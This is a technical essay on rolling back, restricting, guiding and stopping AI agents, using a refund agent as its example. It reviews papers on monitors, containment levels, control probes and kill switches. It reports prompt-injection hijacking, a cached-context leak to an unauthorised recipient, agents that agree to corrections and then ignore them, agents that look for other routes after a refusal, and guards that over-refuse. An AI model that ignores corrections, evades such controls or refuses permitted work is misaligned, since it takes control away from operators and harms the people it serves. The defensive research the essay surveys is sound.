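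| Roll back | The context, the environment or both return to an earlier state | Matching copies of both from before the mistake |
| Compensate | A new action offsets an effect that the shop can't erase | Each effect's identifier, amount and recipient, and the values it replaced |
| Restart | A fresh run begins the task again | The original request, the starting state and every effect that has already left the shop |
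| Hand over | A person finishes the work | A short account of what is done, what is open and what is unknown |

The shop has to choose what to record before it knows which of these it will need. If it saves only the conversation, it can send a correction but can't restore its order database. A handover needs the least infrastructure, but a clerk given only a 30-step transcript may take longer to work out what happened than to do the remaining refunds.

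### What the shop can undo

The choice also depends on what the agent has done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world. It sorts actions into four classes by their effect on that world.

| Class | Definition | Example from the refund run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Looking up an order | None needed |
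| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Marking an order "refund pending" | Remove the mark |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Telling a customer that a refund is on its way | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A refund that has settled in the wrong account | None that the shop controls |

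Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing, such as reads. The word usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which would also include marking an order.

An action's class can differ from the one in the table, depending on the circumstances. The shop has compensated for a refund to the wrong customer if that customer agrees to return the money. A second e-mail can correct a wrong delivery date, but it cannot undo giving a customer's home address to a stranger. The shop can withdraw store credit only until the customer spends it.

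Zhai and colleagues conclude from these classes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, compensating for that action takes money or effort. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, such as sending an e-mail, nobody can satisfy the instruction in full, even with a more capable model. The shop can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by holding all e-mails until the end of the run.

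The proof follows directly from the definitions, but the conclusion is useful when a shop designs its tools. It applies only after the agent has acted, so a better model can still avoid sending the wrong e-mail.

Their measure of flexibility is weaker because it counts an agent's tools, not how often the agent uses them. This measure, the reversibility ratio, is the share of tools that are idempotent or reversible. If the refund agent has two lookup tools, a tool for marking orders, a refund tool and an e-mail tool, its ratio is 3/5. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least two-fifths of its actions, or 16 of 40, will be hard to undo. But if ten of the 40 calls are refunds and e-mails, only those ten will be hard to undo.

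### How far back to go

Going further back discards more work and requires more compensation. If the agent has taken *n* steps and returns to the state after step *k*, the cost is

cost(*k*) = compensation for steps *k*+1 to *n* + work discarded from steps *k*+1 to *n*

Both parts grow as *k* gets smaller, so the acceptable point with the smallest total is just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction. Zhai and colleagues call this earliest-conflict rollback. Their software uses a model to check whether each compensable or irreversible action still fits, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first that doesn't. Conflicts with reversible actions and lookups don't affect which point it chooses.

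They tested the rule on StreamBench, which has three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Just after the agent took its first action that it couldn't exactly undo, the user changed the request to one that contradicted it. In one run, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. A second model then read the contents of e-mails and bookings, along with the agent's report, and scored the outcome from 1 to 5.

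The table gives the averages for DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs for each response to the change.

| Response | Quality | Steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the new request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Full restart, with compensation | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Continue with the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
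| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

Rollback and restart produced work of about the same quality (they differed by roughly 0.1 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero), but restarting discarded 14.6 times as many steps.

That ratio is largely due to timing. The change arrived right after the conflicting action, so the rule rarely had more than one step to discard. In tests with a scripted stand-in for the model, it discarded 2.1 steps when the change came after all the costly actions, compared with 7.67 for a restart. Although rollback discarded fewer steps, its runs were only 9% shorter in total than restarts and used 17% more tokens.

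For additions, such as inviting another department, continuing worked as well as rolling back (3.63 against 3.60). For new restrictions, such as a lower budget, continuing scored 1.92 and rolling back scored 2.72, because the agent had already broken the new limit.

The result was weaker with Claude Haiku 4.5, where rollback scored 2.07, restarting 2.48 and ignoring the user 2.08. Preserving work seems to help only when the model can make a sensible new plan partway through a task. These are older models working with simulated tools, so the evidence supports the rule as a reasonable default for changed requests, but not as a reliable way to recover every run.

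### Rewinding a coding agent

An agent's own mistake is harder to trace than a user's change of mind, because no message records when it happened or what it was. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself find where the mistake began.

The software attaches to the harness at each model call and tool call. For a model call, it records the messages, settings, list of tools and reply. For a tool call, it records the tool's name, arguments and result or error. It also saves the files in the working folder after every call, so each record identifies their state before and after the call.

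The agent has two extra tools for returning to an earlier point. The first takes a short reason and returns up to 80 earlier points, each with a summary of what the model wrote and which files changed next. The second takes the chosen point and a note on what failed and what to try instead. The software then ends the process and starts a new one, restoring the files and refilling the context from its records without repeating the old calls. The agent gets all its notes so far in one system message and makes its next decision live.

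Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench to test this. Its 82 engineering tasks have 5 to 12 requirements each, and after every submission the agent learns only which requirement it failed first. A run ends when the agent passes the task or fails the same requirement five times in a row. Restarted runs began with clean files and a record of earlier failures.

| Test | Continue | Restart | Rewind |
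|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and catalogue a collection that included six deliberately broken files, without changing those files. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode and overwrote them. When the agent continued from there, it made new broken files that didn't match the originals, and it stopped with nine of ten requirements met. Restarting recovered the originals but lost the finished repair, and the last of 26 attempts met eight requirements. When the agent was rewound to just before the catalogue step, it kept the repair, chose the right mode and met all ten.

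MettleBench probably favours rewinding more than ordinary work does. Zhuang and colleagues included only tasks in which doing things in the wrong order causes a failure, and many involve operations that the agent's tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewinding solved four more of the 89 tasks than continuing did, which could be chance. In a more direct comparison, both methods started from the same 50 failed runs, and rewinding rescued 15 while continuing rescued four.

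AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder. It can't undo a network request, so it wouldn't help with call 23. It also relied on a signal from the benchmark to alert the agent that something was wrong, and few teams have such a signal.

### Undoing changes at outside services

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to outside services that offer no undo function. Its software sits between the agent and the service. When the agent changes a database, the software saves the old values, makes the change and records the affected rows in one transaction. A rollback restores the saved values, starting with the newest change, and then restores the agent's files and running programs.

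The order in which the software undoes changes matters. Suppose the agent raises a customer's credit from €10 to €50 and later to €90. Undoing the newest change first restores €50 and then €10, but undoing the oldest first restores €10 and then €50, which leaves the customer with €40 too much. The algorithm in *Revisable by Design* runs from oldest to newest, so it would need changing before it could correctly undo edits by restoring earlier values.

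Before saving a copy, Planarian waits for running calls to finish and holds back new ones, so that nothing changes between saving the first half of the copy and the second. It refuses any call that it doesn't know how to compensate for. This rule is safe for experiments, but a shop that applied it to bank payments could never issue a refund. The shop would need to exempt irreversible payments and check them more strictly before they go through.

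In tests on system and database administration, all this added 1% to 3% to completion time. The working version handles only database commands and assumes nobody else changes the same data. If a clerk corrects a balance after the agent has edited it, restoring the agent's saved value would erase the correction.

### A refund that the agent remembers

The agent's context and its environment have to return to the same point in time. *Belayer* (2026), which recovers agents after failures during training, restores files, running software and the model's context this way.

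Suppose that at call 15 the refund agent correctly adds €40 of store credit for order 4417. The shop later rolls its database back to before call 15 to remove a different error. The outcome depends on what it does with the context:

| | Database keeps the credit | Database goes back to before call 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Context keeps the credit | The two agree | The agent tells the customer about €40 that no longer exists |
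| Context goes back to before call 15 | The agent may add another €40 | The two agree |

In the top right case, the context still contains the tool's "success" message. An agent that trusts this message has no reason to issue the credit again and may close the order. The shop will probably learn from the customer that the credit is missing.

The bottom left case can repeat an action, as a resumption can, but the repeat can be harder to catch. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), software restores an agent to a point before a bank transfer that has already gone through. The model then requests the transfer again with a different reference number, so the bank accepts it as new. The shop should therefore store each request's identifier where a rollback doesn't affect it, and reuse that identifier when the request is repeated.

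Zhuang and colleagues measured how much it matters that the context and files match by leaving out one part of AgentRewind at a time. Success on MettleBench fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when the software rewound the context but left the files alone, well below the 62.2% success rate of agents that never rewound. When it restored the files but kept the old context, success was 65.9%.

Planarian keeps the old context so that the agent can learn from its failures, and appends a notice that describes the restored state. This depends on the model giving the notice more weight than the longer context that contradicts it. AgentRewind's results suggest that cutting the old context works better, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

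Cutting the text doesn't solve everything either. AgentRewind carries a note back, which clearly helps, since success fell to 51.2% without it. But *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that information kept across a rollback may have become false, and that AgentRewind doesn't track this. For example, "Order 4417 has its credit" is no longer true after a rollback, though "Look up the account on the order first" is still good advice. The shop could let the agent write the advice and have software fill in the facts from the restored database.

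### Deleted text that still affects the model

Even when the transcript and the database agree, the discarded steps may still affect the model. Some applications keep the server's stored keys and values between requests to save time. If the application deletes part of the conversation but continues from the old keys and values, the deleted part can still influence the next reply.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with seven open-weight models. In each of 63 cases, the agent read material that named an unauthorised recipient for a sensitive document, and the application then rejected and deleted that material. The model chose a recipient in its next step, once with the old stored values and once with values recomputed from the cleaned transcript, and received identical new text both times. It sent the document to the unauthorised recipient in 25 cases with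 the old values and in none with the recomputed values.

The 25 failures don't show how often this happens, because Zhang and Yang constructed the cases. Two of the models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. But the part of the stored text that named the recipient clearly caused the failures, because all 25 disappeared when the researchers replaced only that part.

LangGraph's rollback function didn't help, because it restores the messages but isn't guaranteed to restore the server's stored values. An instruction to distrust rejected material reduced failures in five of the models from 25 to 14.

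The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's stored values and continues from them. Servers such as vLLM normally match stored values to the text of each new request, so they don't reuse values from deleted text. Zhang and Yang couldn't tell what commercial providers do internally. An operator who keeps a session's stored values can recompute them, truncate them to the rollback point, or restore a copy saved at that point. Each method stopped the failures, and none requires restarting the server or disturbing other users.

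### Replacing a reply that is still running

Sometimes a correction arrives while the model is still working on the old request. The server should discard the old reply at once but keep its work on the text that both requests share. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, built a system called RETIRE that does both by giving each attempt a version number. The replacement takes five stages:

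1. *Advance.* The server makes the new version current and refuses any output that carries the old number.
2. *Fence.* It stops starting work for the old version and makes sure that no unfinished work can still alter the stored values.
3. *Align.* It compares the two contexts and finds the completed values that the new version can use.
4. *Resume.* It starts the new version from those values.
5. *Reclaim.* It frees the old version's memory in the background.

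The first stage is needed because ordinary cancellation doesn't recall text already waiting for delivery. In 18 trials with vLLM, applications received a total of 170 tokens from replies they had already cancelled. The third stage avoids the problem Zhang and Yang found, because the new version inherits values only for text still in its context.

When the old and new prompts overlapped by 90%, RETIRE reduced the time from the revision to the first token of the new reply by a median of 17.1%, from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds, compared with a server that recomputed everything. Faster stopping alone saved 5.6%, and reuse alone saved 10.3%. When vLLM's ordinary cache still held all the shared text, RETIRE was within 2% of it, so the gain depends on whether other users' requests have pushed that text out of memory.

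The benefit was much larger when revisions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded coding-agent interruptions, which contained 24 revisions in three bursts. All nine final versions in this single replay produced output with RETIRE, compared with three under ordinary cancellation, where obsolete work blocked the queue. The prompts were artificial and shared no text, so the gain came entirely from stopping old work sooner.

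RETIRE controls what the model's server does and leaves outside actions to the agent's own software. The shop could also put the version number on tool calls and have its dispatcher refuse any call with an old number.

### An error at step 12, noticed after step 30

Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's record at step 12 of 40, and the shop notices after step 30. Seven steps have used that record: step 12, four lookups and notes, a €40 store credit at step 16 and an e-mail at step 20. The e-mail sent the right customer's address and purchases to a stranger, which can't be undone. The other 12 steps since the error were harmless lookups and notes for other orders.

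| Way | Steps repeated | Extra corrective steps | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with a correction | 7 | 0 | The disclosure, and €40 in the wrong account |
| Roll back to before step 12 | 19 | 0 | The disclosure |
| Compensate, then continue | 7 | 2 | The disclosure, after an apology |
| Restart from the original state | 30 | 0 | The disclosure |
| Hand over | 7, by a clerk | 2, by a clerk | The disclosure, after an apology |

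The two corrective steps are to withdraw the credit and to ask the stranger to delete the e-mail. The shop should send that request however it chooses to return the agent to its task. After a rollback or restart, the agent's context no longer contains the e-mail, so the shop has to keep a record of it elsewhere to know that it should apologise.

Compensation takes nine steps and rollback takes 19. Rollback would be shorter only if at least 18 of those 19 steps depended on the error. But compensation requires the shop to know which steps were affected. If the agent also concluded at step 12 that it could match customers by surname, the orders that look fine may be wrong too. At three seconds a step, rollback takes this shop an extra half-minute, which is worthwhile because it avoids having to identify the affected steps. A restart adds another 11 steps, all from before the error, and helps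 only if the shop doubts those as well.

The earliest-conflict rule would give a bad result here. The store credit is reversible while it remains unspent, so the first action to which the rule applies is the e-mail. The rule would return the agent to the state after step 19, with the credit still in the wrong account and the wrong record still in the context. Zhai and colleagues assume that only actions that are hard to undo can make earlier work unusable. That is reasonable when a user changes a request, but a mistaken lookup can spoil everything after it. The shop should return the agent to the state before the mistaken lookup.

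None of the five ways reduces the disclosure. If the shop had noticed the error at step 19, four of them would have left it with no lasting harm, and the fifth, a bare correction, would have left only the credit in place.

### Before the limits come off

Suppose the shop rolls the run back and suspends refunds and e-mails while it checks the agent. It should first use software to list every effect in the log, look up each one's current status in the database, at the bank or on the mail server, and compare the results with the agent's context. If a credit appears in only one place, the rollback is incomplete. The agent's own summary can't confirm that the rollback is complete, because the agent writes it from the same context.

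The shop can then let the agent propose its next action without carrying it out. After the rollback, the agent should look up the customer on order 4417. If it drafts another e-mail to the stranger instead, the e-mail won't be sent and the shop will lose only a few seconds. Running the agent from the same state 20 times in a test system would show whether it proposed the right action by luck.

One correct action isn't enough reason to lift the restrictions, since compliance with a correction can fade over the next dozen steps. The shop could keep requiring a clerk to approve refunds and count how many the agent gets right. Five correct refunds in a row are weak evidence, because they are still compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. The shop can lift the limits on lookups and internal notes first, then those on e-mails, and the approval requirement for refunds last. The automatic account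 check can stay permanently.

The shop should also repeat all its checks each time, not only the one that failed. In MettleBench, later work could break a requirement that the agent had already met. A refund agent that now finds the right account every time may have stopped recording its refunds in the shop's books.

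## What an intervention costs the mission

Without intervention, the refund agent makes its 40 calls in two minutes. An intervention can slow the run, discard finished work, remove an ability the agent needs or end a run that was going well. It can also do damage by stopping the agent at a bad moment. Operators should count these problems separately because they have different remedies. For example, a faster check reduces the delay but doesn't reduce false alarms.

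### Where the costs come from

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks each step of a run and takes 0.6 seconds per check. The test tasks averaged about four calls, so checking took 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time. On the refund run, 40 such checks would take 24 seconds. This is a larger share of the total, about a sixth, because the refund agent makes its calls closer together.

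How much work an intervention discards depends mostly on where the agent resumes. A paused run may lose nothing, while a restart repeats every step, including those that went well.

Removing an agent's abilities can harm its mission far more than delaying it does. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks tool calls against formally verified rules. In one test with a read-only setting, no attack that needed to write anything succeeded, but the agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

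A narrower restriction may interfere with the mission much less. In one method, a model chooses the relevant tools before the run starts. This isn't an intervention in the sense used here, but it shows how missing tools affect an agent's work. In *NOMOS* (2026), this filter reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to 11.8%, and completed harmless tasks from 79.2% to 58.3%. A check on each call stopped every attack and lowered the completion rate by only 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the user's request barely lowered the completion rate but let 31.9% of attacks through. The completion rates are consistent with a test of as few as 24 harmless tasks, in which case the agent completed two fewer with the check and five fewer with the filter.

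*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports no loss in task completion from filtering an agent's tools. On 76 tasks, agents completed 69.7% of the harmless ones with the filter and 67.1% without it. Any loss seems to depend on whether the filter keeps the tools the task needs.

In the same comparison, a classifier that looks for planted instructions reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.7% to 7.9%, but its false alarms also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 67.1% to 42.1%.

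The same kind of guard can reduce task completion much more in one setting than in another. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), the rule-based guard AgentSpec barely changed the completion of safe tasks (63.8%, against 64.8% without a guard) and had a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. When *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, task success fell from 82.9% to 58.1%. The rules probably suited one kind of work better than the other, so the shop should measure a guard's effect on its own refunds.

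Advice can also make an agent stop when it should continue. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents carry out an analysis when its prerequisites are met and stop when they aren't. Telling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was allowed to stop raised its correct stops from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to go ahead fell from 82% to 67%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this advice helps only when the agent should stop on more than about 21% of tasks. A prompt that stated the actual rules worked better for a DeepSeek model, whose correct stops rose by 25 points with almost no loss elsewhere.

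### When stopping leaves things worse

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, and someone stops it after 6,000. If the website already uses the new database, 4,000 customers can't log in. If it still uses the old one, new orders keep changing records the agent has already copied, so the copies become outdated. In both cases, the damage grows while the agent is stopped, so stopping it partway doesn't leave the system in a safe state.

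The shop can avoid most of this loss by having the agent copy the records while the old database stays in use, carry over any later changes, check the result and then switch the website over in one step. Stopping the agent would then leave the website with a working database, either the old one before the switch or the new one after it, and would at worst waste some copying.

Control engineers often have a better option than stopping a machine. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. Engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. During operation, software switches to the simple controller if the complex controller's next command could take the machine outside those states. An aircraft would then keep flying, though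 perhaps less efficiently.

An agent with open-ended tasks rarely has such a substitute. Engineers can describe an aircraft's state with a limited set of numbers, such as its speed and height, but the state of a refund run includes what the agent has promised each customer. Nobody can list every state from which that run can recover, and no simple program can settle a complaint about a damaged sofa. The migration is an exception because a fixed script can move the data to either of its two acceptable end states. For refunds, the nearest substitute is a queue for a clerk, which is safe but slow.

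*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails trained through reinforcement learning to replace an agent's risky actions with safe ones. In simulated driving and e-commerce, the guardrails kept agents away from disasters while preserving their task performance. Software can recognise the disasters in these two settings, which are collisions and bankruptcy. Because the guardrails' behaviour is learned, they lack the simplicity that makes a Simplex backup easy to verify.

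### Comparing the expected costs

Once the shop has estimated these costs, it can compare its options with a single formula:

expected cost = *p* × *H* × (1 − *e*) + *c*

Here *p* is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the run will do harm if left alone, and *H* is the size of that harm. A response prevents a share *e* of the harm and causes an average total loss *c*, including delay, lost work and damage from stopping.

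All the numbers in this example are invented. Doing nothing prevents no harm and costs nothing. Guiding the agent prevents 60% of the harm and costs €1, restricting it prevents 90% and costs €10, and stopping it prevents 99% and costs €100.

| Chance and size of harm | Do nothing | Guide | Restrict | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing €40 | €0.80 | €1.32 | €10.08 | €100.01 | Do nothing |
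| 25% chance of losing €40 | €10 | €5 | €11 | €100.10 | Guide |
| 2% chance of losing €20,000 | €400 | €161 | €50 | €104 | Restrict |
| 25% chance of losing €20,000 | €5,000 | €2,001 | €510 | €150 | Stop |

Only the expected harm, *p* × *H*, matters here. Guiding becomes worthwhile when it exceeds €1.67, restricting when it exceeds €30, and stopping when it exceeds €1,000.

The probability has to account for false alarms. If only 7% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier calculation with rare harmful calls, the expected harm behind an alarm about a €40 refund is €2.80. Guiding the agent is then the cheapest response, and stopping it would make no sense.

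A high cost of stopping can also change which intervention is cheapest. Suppose the agent in the last row is halfway through the badly planned migration, and stopping it costs €3,000 instead of €100. Stopping now has an expected cost of €3,050, while restricting still costs €510. At a 25% chance of harm, stopping would be the cheapest choice only if the potential loss exceeded about €133,000.

*e* and *c* aren't fixed, although the formula treats them as if they were. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that error rates measured on recorded runs may no longer apply once blocking changes what an agent proposes next. The agent may give up after a refusal or find a worse route to the same goal. The shop should estimate both values by running the agent with the intervention in place, because testing a guard on old logs doesn't show how the agent would respond to it.

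### A scale from normal operation to safe state

An operator can't work through these estimates during a run. A graduated response settles them in advance, with restrictions that tighten as the evidence gets worse. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes such a scale for military agents, based on six measures between 0 and 1.

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
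| Interpretation | 1 minus the average difference between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | The correction ratio (actual change in behaviour divided by intended change), divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 minus the largest gap in confidence between agent and operator, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | The share of the irreversibility budget still unspent | 0.3 |
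| Synchronisation | 1 minus the time since the last status check, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | The share of agents that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 |

The control score is the lowest of the six:

control score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

The score is the minimum of the results because, in an average, five good results could mask one failure. An agent that understands its orders perfectly but ignores every correction therefore scores near zero. The score then determines one of five levels.

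| Score | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated | Operators make more checks and review the mission actively |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted | The agent may take only reversible actions, and its irreversibility budget is frozen |
| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal | The agent may only preserve itself, and every action needs authorisation |
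| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent follows a predefined safe behaviour and takes no autonomous action |

The irreversibility budget limits the combined effect of actions that each look minor. Every tool call has a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause for new authorisation when the total reaches the budget. If a refund scores 0.5, a budget of 5.0 covers ten refunds. The budget couldn't identify call 23, since a wrong refund scores the same as a right one, but it would limit how many wrong refunds one run could issue.

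The correction ratio is useful against an agent that agrees with its operator and then carries on as before. Before deployment, the ratio must be at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. During a mission, the system occasionally sends control probes, which are small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary commands. If the agent stops responding to them, the operator finds out before giving an important order.

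A belief reset removes conclusions that the agent may have drawn from bad information. A partial reset returns only the disputed conclusions to a neutral starting point and rebuilds them from approved sources. A full reset restores the agent's whole picture of the situation to a baseline. The system also traces the source of the bad information and flags it for the other agents. For a language model, this requires finding every passage in the context that depends on that source, which is difficult if the agent has mixed several sources in one summary.

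A more basic weakness of the belief measure is that it only tracks disagreement between the agent and the operator. It falls just as far when the agent is right and the operator is wrong, in which case a reset would delete a correct conclusion.

The lowest level can also do harm. A hovering drone takes no autonomous action, but it uses up its battery and may be easy to shoot down. "Return to base" is safer in some places and more dangerous in others, so the commander has to choose the safe behaviour for each phase of the mission.

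### Eight drones over a river

Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The mission's numbers therefore show how the framework is meant to work but aren't evidence that it does.

| Minute | What happens | Score and level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92, normal |
| 23 | False sensor data persuade three drones that there is an important target near the crossing | 0.64, elevated |
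| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away | 0.58, restricted |
| 33 | A partial belief reset removes that drone's false conclusions | 0.71, elevated |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | 0.86, normal |

The score at minute 28 is 0.58 because the formula takes the lowest of the measures, which is the belief measure. The correction measure is the next lowest at 0.67, so the score would still be 0.58 if the drone had obeyed the correction perfectly. The formula therefore doesn't support Sahoo's claim that the score shows the compound effect of a false belief and a weak response to correction. Because a minimum reflects only the worst failure, an agent with one problem can get the same score as an agent with five.

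Sahoo also calculates the correction measure inconsistently. At minute 28, the drone's correction ratio of 0.4 gives a measure of 0.67 only if the target is 0.6. The ratios of 0.92 at the start and 0.88 at minute 33 give measures of 0.92 and 0.88, which requires a target of 1.0. With that target, the control score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the border between restricted and minimal. Sahoo also describes the correction measure at minute 28 as below its alert threshold, but 0.67 is above the threshold of 0.6.

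The scenario omits a step that the recovery at minute 45 requires. The irreversibility measure is 0.71 at minute 33 and can't rise by itself, because spent budget isn't restored. The control score can therefore be no higher than 0.71 at minute 45, which would keep the drones at the elevated level. With a budget of 5.0, a measure of 0.71 means that 1.45 has been spent. To reach 0.86, the commander would have to raise the budget to about 10.4 or reset the count.

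Even in a corrected scenario, an agent that has spent more than 40% of its budget could take only reversible actions, because the irreversibility measure would fall below 0.6. In the refund example, the fifth refund would bring the measure to 0.5. The agent could never issue a sixth, although its budget covers ten and all five refunds may have been correct. The low score would also trigger a mandatory incident review. The budget would work better as a separate limit, because spending it isn't evidence that the operator is losing control.

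### Four levels of containment

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), based on work at the bank Barclays, uses four levels of containment instead of Sahoo's five. Sahoo sets the level from one score during the mission, while MI9 also adjusts its monitoring to the kind of agent before the run begins. It rates 12 abilities from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity between sessions, and divides the total by 36. If the refund agent scored 14 points, its result would be 0.39, in the second of four tiers. MI9 monitors agents in higher tiers more often.

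During the run, MI9 responds to sequences of events. In one example, a bank transfer puts the monitor into a "pending approval" state, and a manager has 60 seconds to approve the transfer. If the manager doesn't approve it in time, the monitor reports a violation. For call 23, this report would come almost a minute after the payment became final, unless the dispatcher held the payment in the meantime.

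Wang and colleagues argue that wrongly halting legitimate work often does more harm than occasionally missing a violation. That may well be true of small refunds, but the invented figures above show that the answer changes when a single mistake costs €20,000. They also claim that events arriving out of order can make a monitor miss violations but never report false ones. This seems too strong for a rule that looks for a missing approval. If a manager approves in time but the record arrives late, the monitor could report a violation that never happened.

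The MI9 paper reports a high detection rate and few false alarms on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, using records of agent behaviour written by a language model. Such records can show whether the rules recognise a violation, but not how a live agent would react to being contained, so they are weak evidence that four levels of containment preserve more of the agent's work than a simple stop.

### The argument for guiding first

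The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. Shutting down an agent also ends its useful work and may leave a migration or a customer's request unfinished. Check Point adds that if security tools interrupt people's work too readily, users may start to bypass them, an effect that would not appear in measurements of a single run.

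The argument for guiding an agent before stopping it has three premises:

1. Most agents that deviate are overzealous, not under an attacker's control.
2. Guidance prevents harm about as well as blocking does.
3. Guidance lets the agent finish its task.

There is good evidence that agents cause trouble without an attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks with no attack in them, and none was fully correct and safe in every scenario. Check Point also says that overzealous agents are considerably more common than hijacked ones, but a test without attackers can't show whether that is true.

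Even if the premise is true, we can't infer from it how much harm the agent will do. ETN's example of overzealous agents is the Hugging Face break-in, and few people would want to respond to a break-in with a helpful suggestion.

Check Point bases the second premise on its own experiment. ETN reports that offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and that the agents finished their tasks almost as often as without any protection. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the design, so readers can't tell how large a difference "about as well" might cover. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it advertises runtime defence for agents in *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026).

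Academic studies have found similar results, though they compare something slightly different. *MetaPermit* (2026) blocks forbidden calls and tells the agent which condition failed. In 70 attack cases, no attacks succeeded when the agent received this explanation, and two succeeded when the system blocked calls silently. The agent completed the user's task in 60% of cases with explanations and 50% without. With so few cases, both differences could be due to chance.

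A comparison in *LEANGUARD* found that adding feedback to refusals had no clear effect on harm. A judge flagged harmful behaviour in 6.5% of runs with feedback and 5.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.30). In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) report that feedback towards safe alternatives raised task success above that of an undefended agent, and that no attack succeeded.

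All three systems enforce the rule in software and add guidance to that. Check Point's steering likewise blocks dangerous actions and suggests alternatives. The evidence supports explaining a refusal to the agent, but not letting a dangerous call go ahead with a warning.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses activation steering to push a model's replies to harmful requests towards refusal, towards a constructive alternative, or both. Steering only towards alternatives let the most harmful content through, while steering only towards refusal let the least through but rarely produced anything useful. The best compromise steered towards refusal first, then gradually towards the alternative. The tests covered single replies, so the figures may not apply to agents, but refusing before offering an alternative makes sense for a refund too.

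The third premise is the easiest to accept. An agent can't finish its task once its run has ended, so guidance can save some tasks even if it works only occasionally. It can still save fewer than expected, because too many corrections may confuse an agent. AgentTether spaces them out for this reason. The advantage of guidance over an unexplained refusal is also uncertain, because the ten-point difference in the *MetaPermit* test could be due to chance.

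### When an attacker controls the agent

The argument for guidance fails if someone has hijacked the agent through instructions hidden in an e-mail or a web page. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data in one input, so the agent may follow the attacker's text instead of the operator's guidance. A detailed refusal might even help the attacker by showing which condition the next attempt has to meet.

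In the invented cost comparison, restricting the agent was the cheapest response to a 2% chance of losing €20,000. Suppose that with an attacker in control, guidance prevents only 10% of the harm and restriction 70%, because the agent keeps looking for other routes. Guiding then has an expected cost of €361, restricting €130 and stopping €104. Stopping is now the cheapest response, even though the probability and size of the harm are the same.

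Check Point accepts this, and says that a hijacked agent must be stopped immediately and automatically because a person would be too slow. But hijacked agents are hard to recognise in practice. The security company Sophos found that ordinary agents set off rules designed to block attackers. Among its rules against credential theft, the one that fired most often detects programs that decrypt credentials saved in a browser, and it accounted for 42.6% of these detections, counted by machine. An agent with a legitimate reason to use the browser can also decrypt those credentials.

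A better kill switch doesn't solve this problem. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that can end an agent's process, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

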